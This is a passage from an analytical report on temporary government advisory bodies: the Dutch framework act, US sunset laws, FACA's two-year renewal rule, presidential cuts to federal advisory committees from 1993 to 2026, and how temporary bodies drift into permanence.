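A sponsor who can extend a body once can usually do it again. The Netherlands tried to prevent this with a framework act on advisory bodies, published in Staatsblad's *Kaderwet adviescolleges* (1996). The act took effect on 1 January 1997 and offers three ways to set up a body that advises the government on law or policy:

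- A permanent body needs an Act of parliament.
- A temporary body, for a question "limited in time", needs only a royal decree, but it can last no more than four years. The government can extend it once, by up to two years, so its longest possible life is six years. Ministers must tell both houses of parliament at least four weeks before they create or extend one.
- A one-off body gives advice once, on one particular question. A minister can create it by order with the cabinet's agreement, and it lasts as long as the advising does.

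The form that lasts longest is therefore the hardest to create. The cap also prevents a sponsor from extending a familiar body for another couple of years, which would be the easiest decision.

Companion legislation dealt with existing bodies. According to a 1996 progress report in Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's official publications, temporary and one-off bodies covered by the revision act (*Herzieningswet adviesstelsel*) would end or lose their policy advice role on 1 January 1997. Those founded during 1996 had up to one more year. Previously, a body stayed unless a ministry closed it. After the deadline, a ministry that still wanted policy advice had to find or create a body that met the new rules.

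The number of external advisory bodies fell sharply from the 119 that De Vries counted in 1995. Between 1997 and 2000, the government set up 23 permanent bodies, 9 temporary ones and 38 one-off ones. The permanent and temporary bodies together came to about a quarter of the 1995 total, though the comparison is imperfect because the first figure covers one year and the later ones cover four.

The reform was less successful at keeping the numbers down. Four years after the act took effect, de Vries reported that temporary bodies tended to become permanent, that ministries were creating more one-off bodies each year, and that the act seemed to be losing its restraining effect. He put this down partly to officials who did not know what the act was for. Ministers also had practical reasons to prefer one-off bodies, which could start at once and whose reports often attracted publicity. Permanent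 bodies followed an annual programme that ministers had to fix by September, and most of these programmes left too little room for urgent questions.

These findings show that a cap on one legal form leaves the others available, though not that the six-year cap itself pushed ministries towards one-off bodies. The one-off form has no maximum term and ends when the body delivers its advice, which can be delayed. A decade later, the interior ministry still found that compliance with several articles was inadequate and that too few people knew the act (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2011).

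The cap also came under pressure when the government wanted to keep the Advisory Board on Regulatory Burden (known by its Dutch initials, ATR), a temporary body under the framework act. In 2022 the government held a public consultation on a bill to give ATR its own founding statute. One response, Internetconsultatie.nl's *Bijdrage aan internetconsultatie over het wetsvoorstel Instellingswet Adviescollege toetsing regeldruk* (2022), objected that a government may extend a temporary body only once. A founding statute is the lawful way to keep a temporary body beyond the cap, and it at least requires parliament to agree that the need is lasting, whereas a second extension by decree would have made the cap meaningless.

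### Who decides whether the body is still needed

The Dutch act also required permanent and temporary bodies to evaluate their own work at least every four years. De Vries found that these evaluations hardly considered whether a body should be smaller or should continue at all, unsurprisingly, since the evaluators were being asked to consider abolishing their own posts.

Many American states have used sunset laws, under which an agency ends on a set date unless the legislature votes, after a review, to continue it. Colorado passed the first such law in 1976, and 36 states had some version of one by 1982, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Sunset Proposals*. Members of Congress introduced more than 70 sunset bills in 1975 and 1976 alone, but Congress never adopted a general system of review.

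The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) describes the state's system, one of the best documented. An agency usually comes up for review every 12 years and begins by evaluating itself. The commission's staff then assess the agency, starting with whether the state still needs it, and publish recommendations. The commission, made up of ten legislators and two members of the public, holds a hearing and votes on what to recommend to the legislature, which makes the final decision. If the legislature passes no bill, the agency ends, though it may have up to a year to wind up its business.

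Since 1977 Texas has reviewed 603 agencies and programmes, abolishing 42 (about 7 percent) and consolidating 54. Under the expiring default in the earlier illustration, three independent actors would each have to favour keeping an agency with a probability of about 0.98 to produce so few abolitions. The comparison is rough because the law exempts some bodies from abolition, including nine of the 12 in the latest round, according to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Final Results of Sunset Reviews 2024-25* (2025). Even so, an expiring default closes few bodies if nearly everyone with a vote wants to keep them, and most of these agencies license professions, run prisons or do other work that somebody has to do.

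The Texas Lottery Commission ended by default on 1 September 2025 because the legislature had passed neither of the two bills that would have continued it. The lottery still operates, because a separate law moved it and the regulation of charity bingo to the state's licensing department. That law also gave the lottery a new end date in 2029.

The commission regards improvement as much of its purpose, and it estimates that the state has gained $17 for every dollar spent on the commission since 1985. Critics object that because an agency is abolished without its bill, legislators treat the bill as one that must pass, which attracts anybody who wants to add something to it. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a think tank that favours smaller government, argues that special interests have used sunset bills to expand the state. Economists Brian Baugus and Feler Bose, writing for the Mercatus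 Center, describe sunset review as a bargaining tool that gives a legislature more influence over boards that also answer to the governor. Such bargaining over an agency's survival weakened the default in the illustration.

Other states found that the reviews were not worth their cost. South Carolina's auditors carried out 117 over 20 years and recommended 15 terminations, and the state eventually closed two minor agencies. The Center for Effective Government reports that the audits made agencies more transparent but had a negligible effect on state spending, and that the state judged them too expensive. Gersen writes that enthusiasm faded more widely for similar reasons, because the reviews burdened agencies and legislative committees and their benefits were doubtful. *Temporary versus Permanent Legislation* describes legislators as rubber-stamping most of the sunset legislation of that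 period when it came up for extension.

By 1982 North Carolina was the only state to have given up automatic termination, according to *The Status of Sunset in the States* (1982), a survey by Common Cause, which had campaigned for sunset laws. The Mercatus Center found that by 2014 five states had repealed their sunset laws and only three had never had one. The Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) notes that broad review requirements have become more popular over the past two decades.

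Given this record, a temporary body should have a simple end date and a light review. A full audit of the Flood Commission might cost more than running the commission for a year. It would be cheaper to let the commission expire unless the minister publishes a case for extending it and somebody outside the ministry agrees.

### Stopping rules and fresh decision-makers

A sponsor may also be a poor judge of a body's future because people dislike admitting that their own decision has turned out badly. Barry Staw tested this in 1976 with business students who played executives dividing research money between parts of a company. Students who had made the first investment, and then learned that it had gone badly, put more into the same choice than the other students. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment. If it is common, a minister who founded a struggling task force will be too willing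 to give it another year.

In 1997, Boulding, Morgan and Staelin tested ways to make managers less likely to persist with a failing new product. They found that managers persisted less if they had committed in advance to a stopping rule, such as a minimum level of sales, or if somebody new made the decision. The drafter of a founding document can easily include both remedies by defining failure before anyone has a reputation to protect and by giving the decision on renewal to an official who did not create the body.

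Later research has made Staw's finding look less secure. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, repeated his experiment with 365 participants and found no escalation. Participants invested more in the more promising projects. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt asked in 2022 whether changing the person responsible reduces escalation. Their result is listed as mixed in FORRT's replication catalogue, under the entry *Knee-deep in the big muddy*. A preregistered study, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support for Staw.

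The case for a fresh decision-maker is therefore weaker than it looked in 1997, at least as a cure for a psychological bias. In the title of a 2016 paper with Guha, Boulding and Staelin themselves asked whether the decision-maker really needs to change. The case for a stopping rule depends less on these experiments, because even an unbiased sponsor has to know what the body was supposed to achieve by the end date. That is easiest to agree on before the first meeting.

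## Requiring regular renewal under the US Federal Advisory Committee Act

Under the US Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) of 1972, an advisory committee that the President or an agency creates ends after two years unless its creator renews it. This rule applies to about a thousand committees. Unlike the Dutch act, FACA does not limit the number of renewals.

### Committees that nobody could count

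Presidents have taken advice from temporary groups since at least 1794, when George Washington appointed commissioners to investigate the Whiskey Rebellion, a tax revolt in Pennsylvania. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committees* traces Congress's attempts to control such groups back to the 1840s. A 1909 law banned spending on any commission, council or board that was not "authorized by law", but government lawyers interpreted the phrase broadly. Elmer Staats, head of the General Accounting Office (GAO), told Congress in *A Study of the Utilization and Operations of Interagency and Public Advisory Committees* (1970) that a committee counted as authorized if its task related to something the government was already allowed to do.

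In 1970 a House subcommittee tried to count the committees. The House Committee on Government Operations' *Federal Advisory Committee Act* (1972) reports that the subcommittee could only estimate the number, at between 2,600 and 3,200, because many agencies could not list their own committees. One agency reported 383, then corrected this to 420 and later to 511. Senator William Roth repeated the estimate in the Senate in May 1971, when he complained that Congress had failed to supervise the committees' growth.

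The estimate included about 900 interagency committees. That left more than 1,800 advisory bodies, which cost about $75 million a year.

After further hearings, some members of Congress concluded that advisory committees were useful in general but that many had "outlived their usefulness". The figures only modestly support "many". Of the 1,510 committees that answered the House inquiry, at least 51 (about 3 percent) had not met for two years or more. The true share of inactive committees may have been higher, since an idle committee is less likely to answer a questionnaire, and a committee can meet regularly without being useful.

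Staats gave the President's Council on Physical Fitness as an example of an idle body that survived. In 1966 his office asked the Bureau of the Budget, which supervised such bodies for the President, to consider whether the council should continue. The council had not met since 1963, although its staff were operating almost as an independent agency. The bureau kept it because it thought the fitness programme still benefited from the public support of such a body. Staats told Congress that even a committee that exists in name only does some harm, because it confuses officials and the public.

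### Kennedy's two-year limit

Advisory committees were already subject to a two-year limit when the House subcommittee began counting them. President Kennedy's Executive Order 11007, signed in February 1962, ended an advisory committee two years after its formation unless the head of the department or agency acted to continue it. Congress later wrote essentially the same rule into FACA. Eight years after Kennedy signed the order, nobody knew how many committees existed or how many had passed their end date.

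The order had several weaknesses. It covered committees that agencies had formed or were using, but not those that Congress or the President had created. It also let the agency that received a committee's advice decide whether to extend the committee. The most serious weakness was probably the lack of a list of committees, because nobody can enforce an end date on a committee they don't know exists. According to the House Committee on Government Operations, even the President's office could not provide a complete list of the committees created to advise him.

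The Bureau of the Budget, which became the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) in 1970, never assigned more than one person to enforce the order, and that person may not have worked on it full-time. In March 1970 one of its officials promised Congress a revised directive on committees soon. In June 1971 another official said it would be ready in about three weeks, and in November a third hoped to have it out within 60 days. It had still not appeared in April 1972. OMB also said it had cut the number of advisory committees from 1,400 to 1,100, but it did not answer a request for a list of those it had eliminated.

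OMB argued that it could control committees more flexibly by regulation than Congress could by law. In 1970, Staats had also thought legislation unnecessary, because the order already contained almost everything in a bill the House had passed in 1957. The House nevertheless passed the new bill in 1972 by 357 votes to 9, and President Nixon signed the final version that October.

### What the 1972 Act requires

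FACA limits who can create an advisory committee. The U.S. Code's *Establishment and purpose of advisory committees* requires that a statute or the President specifically authorize the committee, or that the head of an agency formally determine that it is in the public interest. The agency head must first consult the General Services Administration (GSA), which took over supervision of the Act from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) in 1977. The agency must also announce the decision in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

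A committee needs a public charter before it can meet. The charter states its objectives, duties, expected cost, number of meetings and likely end date. Copies go to the agency head, the responsible committees of Congress, GSA and the Library of Congress. Together, the charters give officials a list of committees, which they lacked in the 1960s.

A committee's membership must be "fairly balanced" in the points of view it represents. The House committee had objected to a meeting about a planned national inventory of industrial waste, at which all the government's outside advisers came from industry. Meetings must be open to the public, usually with at least 15 days' notice, unless they cover subjects such as classified information or confidential data in grant applications.

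Stuessy and Marchsteiner write that a designated federal officer calls each meeting, approves the agenda and must be present. Unlike the members of the invented Flood Commission, the members of a federal committee therefore cannot carry on by themselves after their sponsor loses interest.

The rules on ending a committee are in the U.S. Code's *Termination of advisory committees* (2022). A new committee terminates no later than two years after its establishment, with two exceptions:

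- If the President or a federal officer established the committee, either the President or that officer can renew it. They must do so before it expires, and each renewal lasts two years.
- If an Act of Congress established the committee, Congress can set a different duration by law.

A committee must file a new charter after each renewal. A committee that Congress established must file one every two years even if it does not need renewal, and it can do nothing but prepare the charter until it files.

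The Act sets no test for renewal and requires only "appropriate action" by whoever created the committee. GSA's regulations add a test for discretionary committees, which are those an agency chose to set up or a law permits but does not require. The agency has to explain why the committee is essential to its business and in the public interest, and why the agency could not do the work itself, through an existing committee or by other means such as a public hearing.

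### Two committees at the two-year mark

The Black Hills National Forest Advisory Board advises the US Department of Agriculture and expires after two years unless the Secretary of Agriculture renews it. To renew a discretionary board like this one, the department submits the three explanations and a plan for balancing the membership to GSA's Committee Management Secretariat. It then files a new charter, which starts another two-year term.

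If the department misses the date, the board ends. This may have happened in 2023, when the department announced plans to "reestablish" the board and invited nominations for members. GSA asks for the same three explanations whether an agency is renewing a committee or re-establishing one, so a sponsor who accidentally lets a committee lapse can restore it after some delay.

A statutory committee, meaning one that an Act of Congress requires, may never face a decision on renewal. When Congress provided for an advisory council for the Greenhouse Gas Technical Assistance Provider and Third-Party Verifier Program, it applied FACA to the council but exempted it from the Act's two-year termination rule. The council must still file a new charter after two years, but nobody has to decide whether it should continue.

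A missed filing would end the forest board but only suspend the greenhouse gas council's work. GSA treats a committee with no end date and no approved charter as "administratively inactive", which means it cannot do business until it has an approved charter. It still exists in law, and only Congress can abolish it.

Congress required the Advisory Committee on Data for Evidence Building to end no later than two years after its first meeting, but waived FACA's termination section for the National Quantum Initiative Advisory Committee.

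### Why renewal became routine

The agency that receives a discretionary committee's advice also decides whether the committee continues, which makes expiry by default much less effective. Renewal takes some paperwork, but refusing it can disappoint prominent people who gave their time.

The agency does have one reason to close a committee, since it usually has to provide staff and other support. According to the Congressional Research Service, 1,009 committees cost the government about $368 million in the 2015 fiscal year, more than half of it for federal support staff. The average was roughly $364,000 per committee, which a small office would notice but a large department could easily overlook.

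GSA provides a fairly weak outside check. The Act requires the agency head to consult GSA but leaves the decision to the agency head. Stuessy and Marchsteiner refer to GSA approving new committees and charters, however, so its staff may have more influence in practice than the consultation requirement alone would give them. GSA also reviews every committee each year and can recommend that the responsible authority merge or abolish it, but it relies on information that the agencies supply about their own committees.

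These reviews started badly under OMB. GAO's *Better Evaluations Needed to Weed Out Useless Federal Advisory Committees* (1977) counted 1,267 committees at the end of 1975. GAO blamed the lack of consistent government-wide standards for managing them on poor leadership and guidance from OMB.

Congress was supposed to check on the committees too, but *The Federal Advisory Committee System* (Gage, 1977) found that most congressional committees did so only sporadically. The annual reports listed some moribund committees as active. About a quarter of the charters that should have been at the Library of Congress were missing, and the library kept its advisory committee material in a large cardboard box until people complained. This evidence comes from the Act's first few years, before GSA took over and, in 1997, put the records online.

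Presidents can also renew many committees in a single order. The first such order, President Ford's *Executive Order 11827* (1975), continued 16 committees the day before the Act would have ended most of them. Ford wrote that officials had examined all the committees and that more than 300 had closed since the Act passed. The deadline had some effect, since his order also confirmed that any older presidential committee he had not listed would end.

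Similar orders have followed, usually every two years. The U.S. Code lists 28 of them up to September 2025, and every president from Ford onwards has signed at least two. The latest continues 22 committees until 30 September 2027 and gives no reasons for keeping any of them. The 22 include the Religious Liberty Commission and seven committees that advise on national monuments.

One of the 22 is the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee. The order that created it under President Reagan said it would end on 31 December 1982 "unless sooner extended". If it lasts until its current end date, it will have outlasted the original one by almost 45 years. Another is the President's Council on Sports, Fitness, and Nutrition, which succeeded the council Staats had complained about.

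Block renewals are only a small part of routine renewal, because committees established by presidential directive made up just 3 percent of the total in the 2023 financial year. Most committees are statutory, and where Congress has waived the two-year limit for one of them, neither the agency nor the President can end it by failing to renew it. The ordinary renewal rule works as Congress described it mainly for discretionary committees, which make up 39 percent of the total, or about 400 committees.

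### How long a renewable committee can expect to last

Under a two-year limit, a committee's expected life depends mostly on how likely its sponsor is to renew it. Suppose the chance of renewal is *r* at the end of every term. The committee is certain to get its first term, has a chance *r* of a second, *r*² of a third, and so on. The expected number of terms is therefore 1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1/(1 − *r*). Since each term lasts two years, the expected life is 2/(1 − *r*) years.

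| Chance of renewal each time | Expected life | Chance of lasting more than 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 years | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 10 years | 11% |
| 0.9 | 20 years | 35% |
| 0.95 | 40 years | 60% |
| 0.98 | 100 years | 82% |

When renewal is already likely, a small increase in its probability greatly extends a committee's expected life. Raising the probability from 0.9 to 0.95 halves the risk of closure at each deadline and so doubles the expected life, from 20 years to 40. The average committee then lasts for most of a career, even though an official who closes one committee in 20 at each deadline may feel that the review is somewhat strict.

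Published renewal rates are hard to find, but a few figures allow rough estimates. More than 300 committees closed before the January 1975 deadline. Estimates of the number that existed before the Act ranged from OMB's 1,100 to the House committee's 1,800, so between about a sixth and a quarter closed, a renewal rate of roughly 73% to 83%. Later rates were probably higher, because this was a one-off clear-out with Congress watching.

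Two of the 16 committees on Ford's list, the Committee for the Preservation of the White House and the President's Commission on White House Fellowships, appear in the 2025 order under the same founding orders. Two more, the fitness council and a committee on intellectual disability, are recognisable under newer orders and different names. If four of the 16 survived about 25 renewals, the average chance of surviving each renewal was about 0.95 and the expected life is 37 years. Counting only the two with unchanged founding orders gives a chance of 0.92 and an expected life of 25 years. The sample is tiny, and Ford had just chosen these committees as worth keeping.

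A third estimate uses statutory committees. There were about 539 in the 2015 financial year, including 20 that began work that year. If that year was typical and the total was steady, the average committee would last about 27 years (539 divided by 20). This is close to the estimates from Ford's list, but many statutory committees do not need renewing, so it measures how long they last rather than how often they are renewed.

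The formula also assumes that every committee has the same chance of renewal, which is wrong. If half of all new committees had a renewal chance of 0.5 and the other half 0.98, the average chance at the first deadline would be 0.74, which would suggest an expected life of under eight years. The actual average would be 52 years, because the second group lasts so long. If sponsors kept creating both kinds in equal numbers, the long-lived kind would eventually make up about 96 percent of existing committees. Most existing committees could therefore be old even if the rule quickly closed half of the new ones.

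### Committees that have good reason to last

Some committees are renewed routinely because their work is ongoing. Most of the members and meetings under FACA are involved in reviewing grants, which is the main reason that 71 percent of meetings in the 2015 financial year were closed to the public. Applications for research money arrive every year, and experts have to judge them. The Food and Drug Administration's advisory committees similarly consider new medicines as companies submit them. A sponsor could dissolve such a panel every two years and appoint a new one, but this would interrupt the work for little benefit.

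This is far from the ideal OMB set out in a 1994 circular, that committees should "get down to the public's business, complete it and then go out of ...". That advice suits a committee with one question to answer, but a grant panel finishes one batch of work and receives another many times a year.

For standing panels, changing the members may be more useful than threatening to end the committee. Staats worried about committees staying too long, but he kept a permanent panel of university educators to advise GAO on recruiting and training auditors. He replaced two or three of them each year, so members served about five years on average. FACA does not require committees to rotate their members. Gage complained in 1977 that it did not limit reappointments, which helped existing members and their friends keep their seats.

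Gage's complaint matters because a standing committee can give an industry a lasting advantage. Her most extreme example was the National Petroleum Council, which advised the Department of the Interior on energy and represented most of the major oil companies. Under pressure, it added a few consumer and environmental members, which she regarded as a token effort. An agency can correct this sort of imbalance when a committee comes up for its two-year renewal, but it has no particular reason to do so if it is content with its advisers.

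Political appointees may also value outside advisers for reasons that have little to do with any single task, a subject that the legal scholars Brian Feinstein and Daniel Hemel discuss in *Outside Advisers Inside Agencies* (2020). An agency head may stay only a few years and depends on career officials for information. A committee of outsiders offers a second opinion, which may be more sympathetic if the appointee chooses the members. A new appointee who dislikes the previous advisers can often replace them when their terms end and keep the committee. The committee then lasts because each new leader finds it useful, even if they want very different advice.

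The Act puts a grant panel, which may be needed indefinitely, on the same two-year cycle as a commission with one report to write. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that studies government procedure, recommended in 2011 that Congress either say how long it intends each new statutory committee to last or define the committee's mission clearly and provide for the committee to end on completing it. A law that took this advice could make a grant panel permanent, instead of leaving it to renew a temporary charter, and could end a single-report committee once it delivered its report.

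## Capping and cutting the number of US advisory committees

Routine renewal closes few advisory committees, so presidents have sometimes tried to reduce the total number. Bill Clinton tried in 1993, and Donald Trump tried in 2019 and 2025. A limit on the total forces officials to close some committees, but they may not choose the ones that are no longer useful.

### The 1993 order

Clinton's Executive Order 12838, signed in February 1993, required agencies to close at least a third of their discretionary committees by the end of that September. OMB then set a ceiling for each agency, for a total of 534 committees. At first agencies needed OMB's approval for each new discretionary committee, but OMB later dropped this rule for agencies below their ceilings.

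GAO told Congress in November 1997 that only 28 of 64 agencies and other bodies had met the deadline. The government as a whole did not reach the one-third target until 1996.

| | 1993 | 1996 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All committees | 1,305 | 1,000 | −23% |
| Discretionary committees | 833 | 530 | −36% |
| Committees required by Congress | 444 | 438 | −1% |
| Committees created by the President | 28 | 32 | +14% |
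| Members per committee | 22 | 30 | +36% |
| Meetings | 4,387 | 5,008 | +14% |
| Total cost in 1993 dollars | $143.9 million | $138.3 million | −4% |

GAO's figures show a one-third fall only for discretionary committees. Two later accounts, the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Order to Reduce the Number of Federal Advisory Committees* (2019) and Stuessy and Marchsteiner, overstate the result by citing GAO for a one-third fall in the overall number.

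The government ended up with far fewer committees but nearly as much committee work. Agencies proposed merging 196 discretionary committees, equal to almost two-thirds of the number that disappeared. In a merger, an agency could move a committee's functions and some of its members to another committee, so the count fell by one while much of the work continued. GAO suggested that mergers might explain why the average committee grew and cost more.

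The total number of meetings rose by 621, although the number of committees fell by 305. If the lost committees had met as often as the average committee in 1993, closing them would have removed about 1,000 meetings a year. Agencies may have closed mostly idle committees, or the remaining committees may have taken over the work of the others. GAO's totals don't show which happened, and only the first would mean that the agencies had chosen well.

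Membership figures call for some caution because officials have counted members differently. GSA reported 36,586 members for the 1997 financial year, including anyone who served at any point in it. GAO asked agencies who was a member on one day, 1 August 1997, and received 28,499 names, though some agencies did not reply. GSA's 1997 figure was 24 percent higher than the total reported for 1996, although there were fewer committees. The increase could reflect a change in counting as well as real growth, so member counts from different years may not be comparable.

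### What the ceilings could not reach

In 1998 GAO surveyed 19 agencies that together ran about 90 percent of the committees. Twelve said the ceilings had not deterred them from seeking new committees, and seven said the ceilings had. Four of those seven said they had to think harder about which committees they needed, which was presumably Clinton's aim. Two agencies said they might have gone without a committee they had good reason to create.

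Agencies could ask OMB to allow them more committees. Three agencies made four such requests between 1995 and 1997, and OMB approved them all. Four requests are too few to show how strict OMB would have been if many agencies had asked, and some agencies may not have tried.

The survey also found that six agencies wanted to close 26 of the committees they sponsored, about 6 percent of all the committees Congress had required. Seventeen of the 26 had held no meetings and cost nothing in 1997. Three more had not met but had cost a total of $4,000, and the other six had held 14 meetings for about $190,000. They included a study committee for the Brule River in Wisconsin and Michigan, and a technical panel on magnetic fusion.

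These were probably the clearest cases of committees that had outlived their use, but Clinton's order did not apply to them because only Congress can end a committee it has required. Three agencies had asked Congress to end 18 such committees over three years, and Congress had ended one. Closing all 26 would have saved about a tenth of one percent of what the government spent on advisory committees, so neither Congress nor the agencies had much financial reason to close them.

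Some agencies suggested letting them end a required committee themselves after notifying Congress. Ten of the 19 thought automatic termination for these committees would be at least moderately helpful, while the other nine expected it to help little or only somewhat.

### The 2019 order and the return to a thousand

In June 2019 Trump's Executive Order 13875 again required agencies to end at least a third of their discretionary committees by the end of September. It exempted panels that review grant applications and committees of independent regulators. It also set a government-wide limit of 350 discretionary committees. Above that limit, an agency needed a waiver from OMB to create another. According to the Congressional Research Service, there were 433 discretionary committees in 2017, possibly including some exempt ones. A one-third cut would have left at most 289, well below the limit.

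The order gave agencies four grounds for choosing a committee to close:

- It had met its objectives.
- Its subject or work was obsolete.
- Another body had taken over its main objectives.
- It cost more than it was worth.

These tests are sensible, but the order fixed the number of closures before anyone had applied them. Suppose an agency has 30 discretionary committees and four of them meet one of the tests. To meet a quota of ten closures, it must end at least six committees that it should have kept. If 15 met a test, the agency could keep five of them and still meet the quota. A quota closes the right number only if whoever sets it already knows roughly how many committees are useless.

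President Biden revoked the order in January 2021. By the 2023 financial year the total was back to 1,021, almost the same as in 1996. Since 1996, discretionary committees had fallen from 530 to about 400, while those required by statute had risen from 438 to about 590, or 58 percent of the total. Agencies had kept their own numbers down for decades, though the ceilings may not be the only reason. Over the same period Congress, which neither order restricted, added enough committees to replace the ones agencies had given up.

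The 2019 order had little visible effect on these totals. The number of discretionary committees was less than 10% lower in 2023 than in 2017.

### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

On 19 February 2025 Trump signed an order to begin reducing the federal bureaucracy. It ended several committees directly, including one on long COVID. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), officials had 30 days to give him a list of other unnecessary committees to close.

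By the end of September 2025 the administration had closed about 160 committees, roughly 15 percent of the total, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Axes Expert Panels at Historic Clip, Defying Agency Advice*. The administration had created six that year when the analysis came out in the autumn. In an average year since 1997, the government had closed 39 committees and created 47. By July 2026 the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that opposes the cuts, counted just over 750 committees across the government, about a quarter fewer than in 2023. It counted closures itself because the official database had no closure counts for the years after 2024.

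Health committees made up nearly half of the closures. Abrams (2026), in *Trump 2.0’s Health Policy Playbook*, a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, found that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) closed 75 of its 273 committees in 2025. Of these, 49 were at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), most of which reviewed grant applications, a type of panel Trump had exempted in 2019. A *Nature* analysis, reprinted as Scientific American's *Key U.S. science panels are being axed—and others are becoming less open*, put the number of HHS closures at 77, compared with two in the 2024 financial year. The National Science Foundation closed 14 of its 52 committees, and NASA closed 6 of its 11. Agencies also closed smaller panels on subjects ranging from economic statistics to fruit and vegetables.

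Many other committees still exist on paper but have stopped working. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed its committees' members on the day Trump took office and left about a dozen committees with no members. NIH did not convene its Scientific Management Review Board in 2025, although Congress requires the board and NIH was reorganising itself. The US Preventive Services Task Force, which recommends medical screening, did not meet between March 2025 and July 2026. An administration that calls no meetings or leaves seats empty can get much of the effect of abolishing a committee that Congress requires.

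Some committees stayed active with new members. In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which recommends how to use vaccines, and replaced them with people he chose. He also appointed a new slate to the government's autism committee. The number of closures therefore understates how much the advice changed.

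### The reasons officials gave

Most official explanations were general. GSA closed its own committee on open government and told Government Executive (2025) that it was carrying out the President's order to reduce waste, fraud, abuse and inflation. A White House spokesman said redundant committees had done little to inform policy during the COVID-19 pandemic. In NPR's *Trump cuts to science advisory boards have long-lasting consequences, researchers say* (2026), the White House describes the closed committees as "redundant, unnecessary, or ineffective" but does not explain individual closures.

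Some officials gave specific reasons for closing committees, and these varied in quality. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) closed its Arthritis Advisory Committee, founded in 1974, because it had met infrequently in recent years. Abrams objects that arthritis affects about a fifth of American adults, but this does not show that the committee was useful.

The Labor Department said that a technical committee advising the Bureau of Labor Statistics had completed its mission. This is harder to accept because, according to its chair, Susan Houseman, the committee was still helping the bureau modernise its surveys as fewer people answered them.

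An Agriculture Department official first told a member of the department's fruit and vegetable committee that the department was ending every committee that the law did not require. The department later told him that the reason was cost. The committee had spent $81,000 in the previous year, mostly on travel, and was willing to meet online.

### What former members say was lost

Former members often say outsiders have lost a way to tell officials things they did not know. Juan Meza, who sat on a mathematics and physical sciences committee at the National Science Foundation, said it had passed on researchers' complaints that mid-sized laboratories lacked support. The foundation created a funding programme for these laboratories in 2016.

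The closed committee on hospital infection control has a stronger record. It had issued 540 recommendations since 1991, and 90 percent went into official guidelines. Hilary Babcock, a former member, told NPR that government scientists know the research but do not work in hospitals, so they may not see how hard a guideline is to follow. The committee had been discussing *Candida auris*, a drug-resistant fungus that spreads between patients.

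The long COVID committee left no such record, because the administration ended it before its first meeting. Its members included patients as well as doctors and researchers. Some had been appointed only recently, so the lack of meetings was not the bad sign it would be in an old committee.

The public also lost opportunities to watch officials take advice. HHS held 91 open committee meetings in 2025, down from an average of 255 a year over the previous decade. Kelly Holley-Bockelmann, who chaired NASA's astrophysics committee, said transparency and accountability were the biggest losses. Nicola Fox, NASA's associate administrator for science, replied that the agency still gets advice in other ways, including from the National Academies, a group of independent scientific institutions.

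These accounts come mostly from people who sat on the committees or campaign for them, and nobody has measured the effect on government decisions. Some critics of the cuts accept that closing some committees is worthwhile. Carrie Wolinetz, who used to run several NIH panels, told *Nature* that some committees become obsolete "vestiges" and that officials should regularly check whether each one still justifies its cost.

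### Replacements and court rulings

As in the 1990s, some of the work moved elsewhere. The Department of Energy replaced six specialist committees with one that covers all of its science and first met in March 2026. Meza, who had also served on one of the six, doubted that a general committee would know enough about each field. NIH passed much of its grant reviewing to temporary panels run by a central office. Christoph Buettner, one of the new panels' leaders, thought the loss in quality outweighed the savings.

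The new NIH panels are outside the Federal Advisory Committee Act, so its rules on openness and balanced membership do not apply to them. The FDA has also held six "expert panels" outside the Act, while its advisory committees met on 15 days in 2025, down from 41 in 2024. Both agencies have found a less regulated way to get advice, as did the Dutch ministries that turned to one-off bodies.

Former advisers have also set up unofficial replacements, including groups on the census, autism and vaccines. These groups can publish recommendations, but no agency has to give them staff or information. The law professor Glen Staszewski says restoring the official committees would be slow because the Act makes it much harder to create a committee than to close one.

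Two court cases have challenged how the administration takes advice. In January 2026 a court ruled against the Department of Energy, which had recruited five critics of mainstream climate science to write a report in private, outside the Act. In March a federal judge in Boston, Brian Murphy, temporarily blocked Kennedy's overhaul of the vaccine committee (CIDRAP, *Federal judge blocks Kennedy’s changes to childhood vaccine policy*). He found that the new appointments probably broke the rule on balanced membership. The government appealed, and in June Woodward and Zorn (2026), in *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule*, asked the appeals court to expedite the case, arguing that one judge had frozen the national immunisation system.

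Both rulings concerned the rules for committees that exist or should have been officially established. Neither reopened a closed committee, and the Act gives a discretionary committee no right to continue.

### Did the cuts find the right committees?

Bloomberg Law found that almost a third of the 2025 closures, or about 50, went against the sponsoring agency's recommendation. That is more committees than the government usually closes in a year. They included a board on which battery companies and aircraft manufacturers discussed the dangers of lithium batteries, and a 58-year-old council on American schools overseas. The State Department had said that no other body could replace the council.

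An agency's recommendation is imperfect evidence, since agencies tend to overvalue the committees they sponsor. However, the other two-thirds of the closures, which agencies had recommended, do not show that the White House chose well either. Agencies have normally closed about 4 percent of committees a year, so closures picked at random would have gone against their wishes almost every time. The actual closures matched agency recommendations far more often, but agency heads serve the President, and some probably recommended closures because he had asked for them. The Agriculture Department first explained that it was ending every committee the law did not require, regardless of whether the committee was useful.

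Legal status also protected unused committees. The 26 that agencies wanted to end in 1998 included 11 at HHS. According to Abrams's list, all 11 were still in the federal database in October 2025, and ten were marked "administratively inactive". HHS had recommended closing another inactive committee, which advised the FDA on explaining risks to the public, but Congress must also approve that closure.

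## Recognising when a temporary body is becoming permanent

A temporary body usually becomes permanent gradually. Its sponsor grants an extension for a sensible reason, then another, until nobody really expects the body to end. Three bodies in the United States and one international body became permanent this way. By contrast, in 2023 the British government openly made a task force permanent within months. Together, these cases show which signs of permanence appear early enough to be useful.

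### SEMATECH

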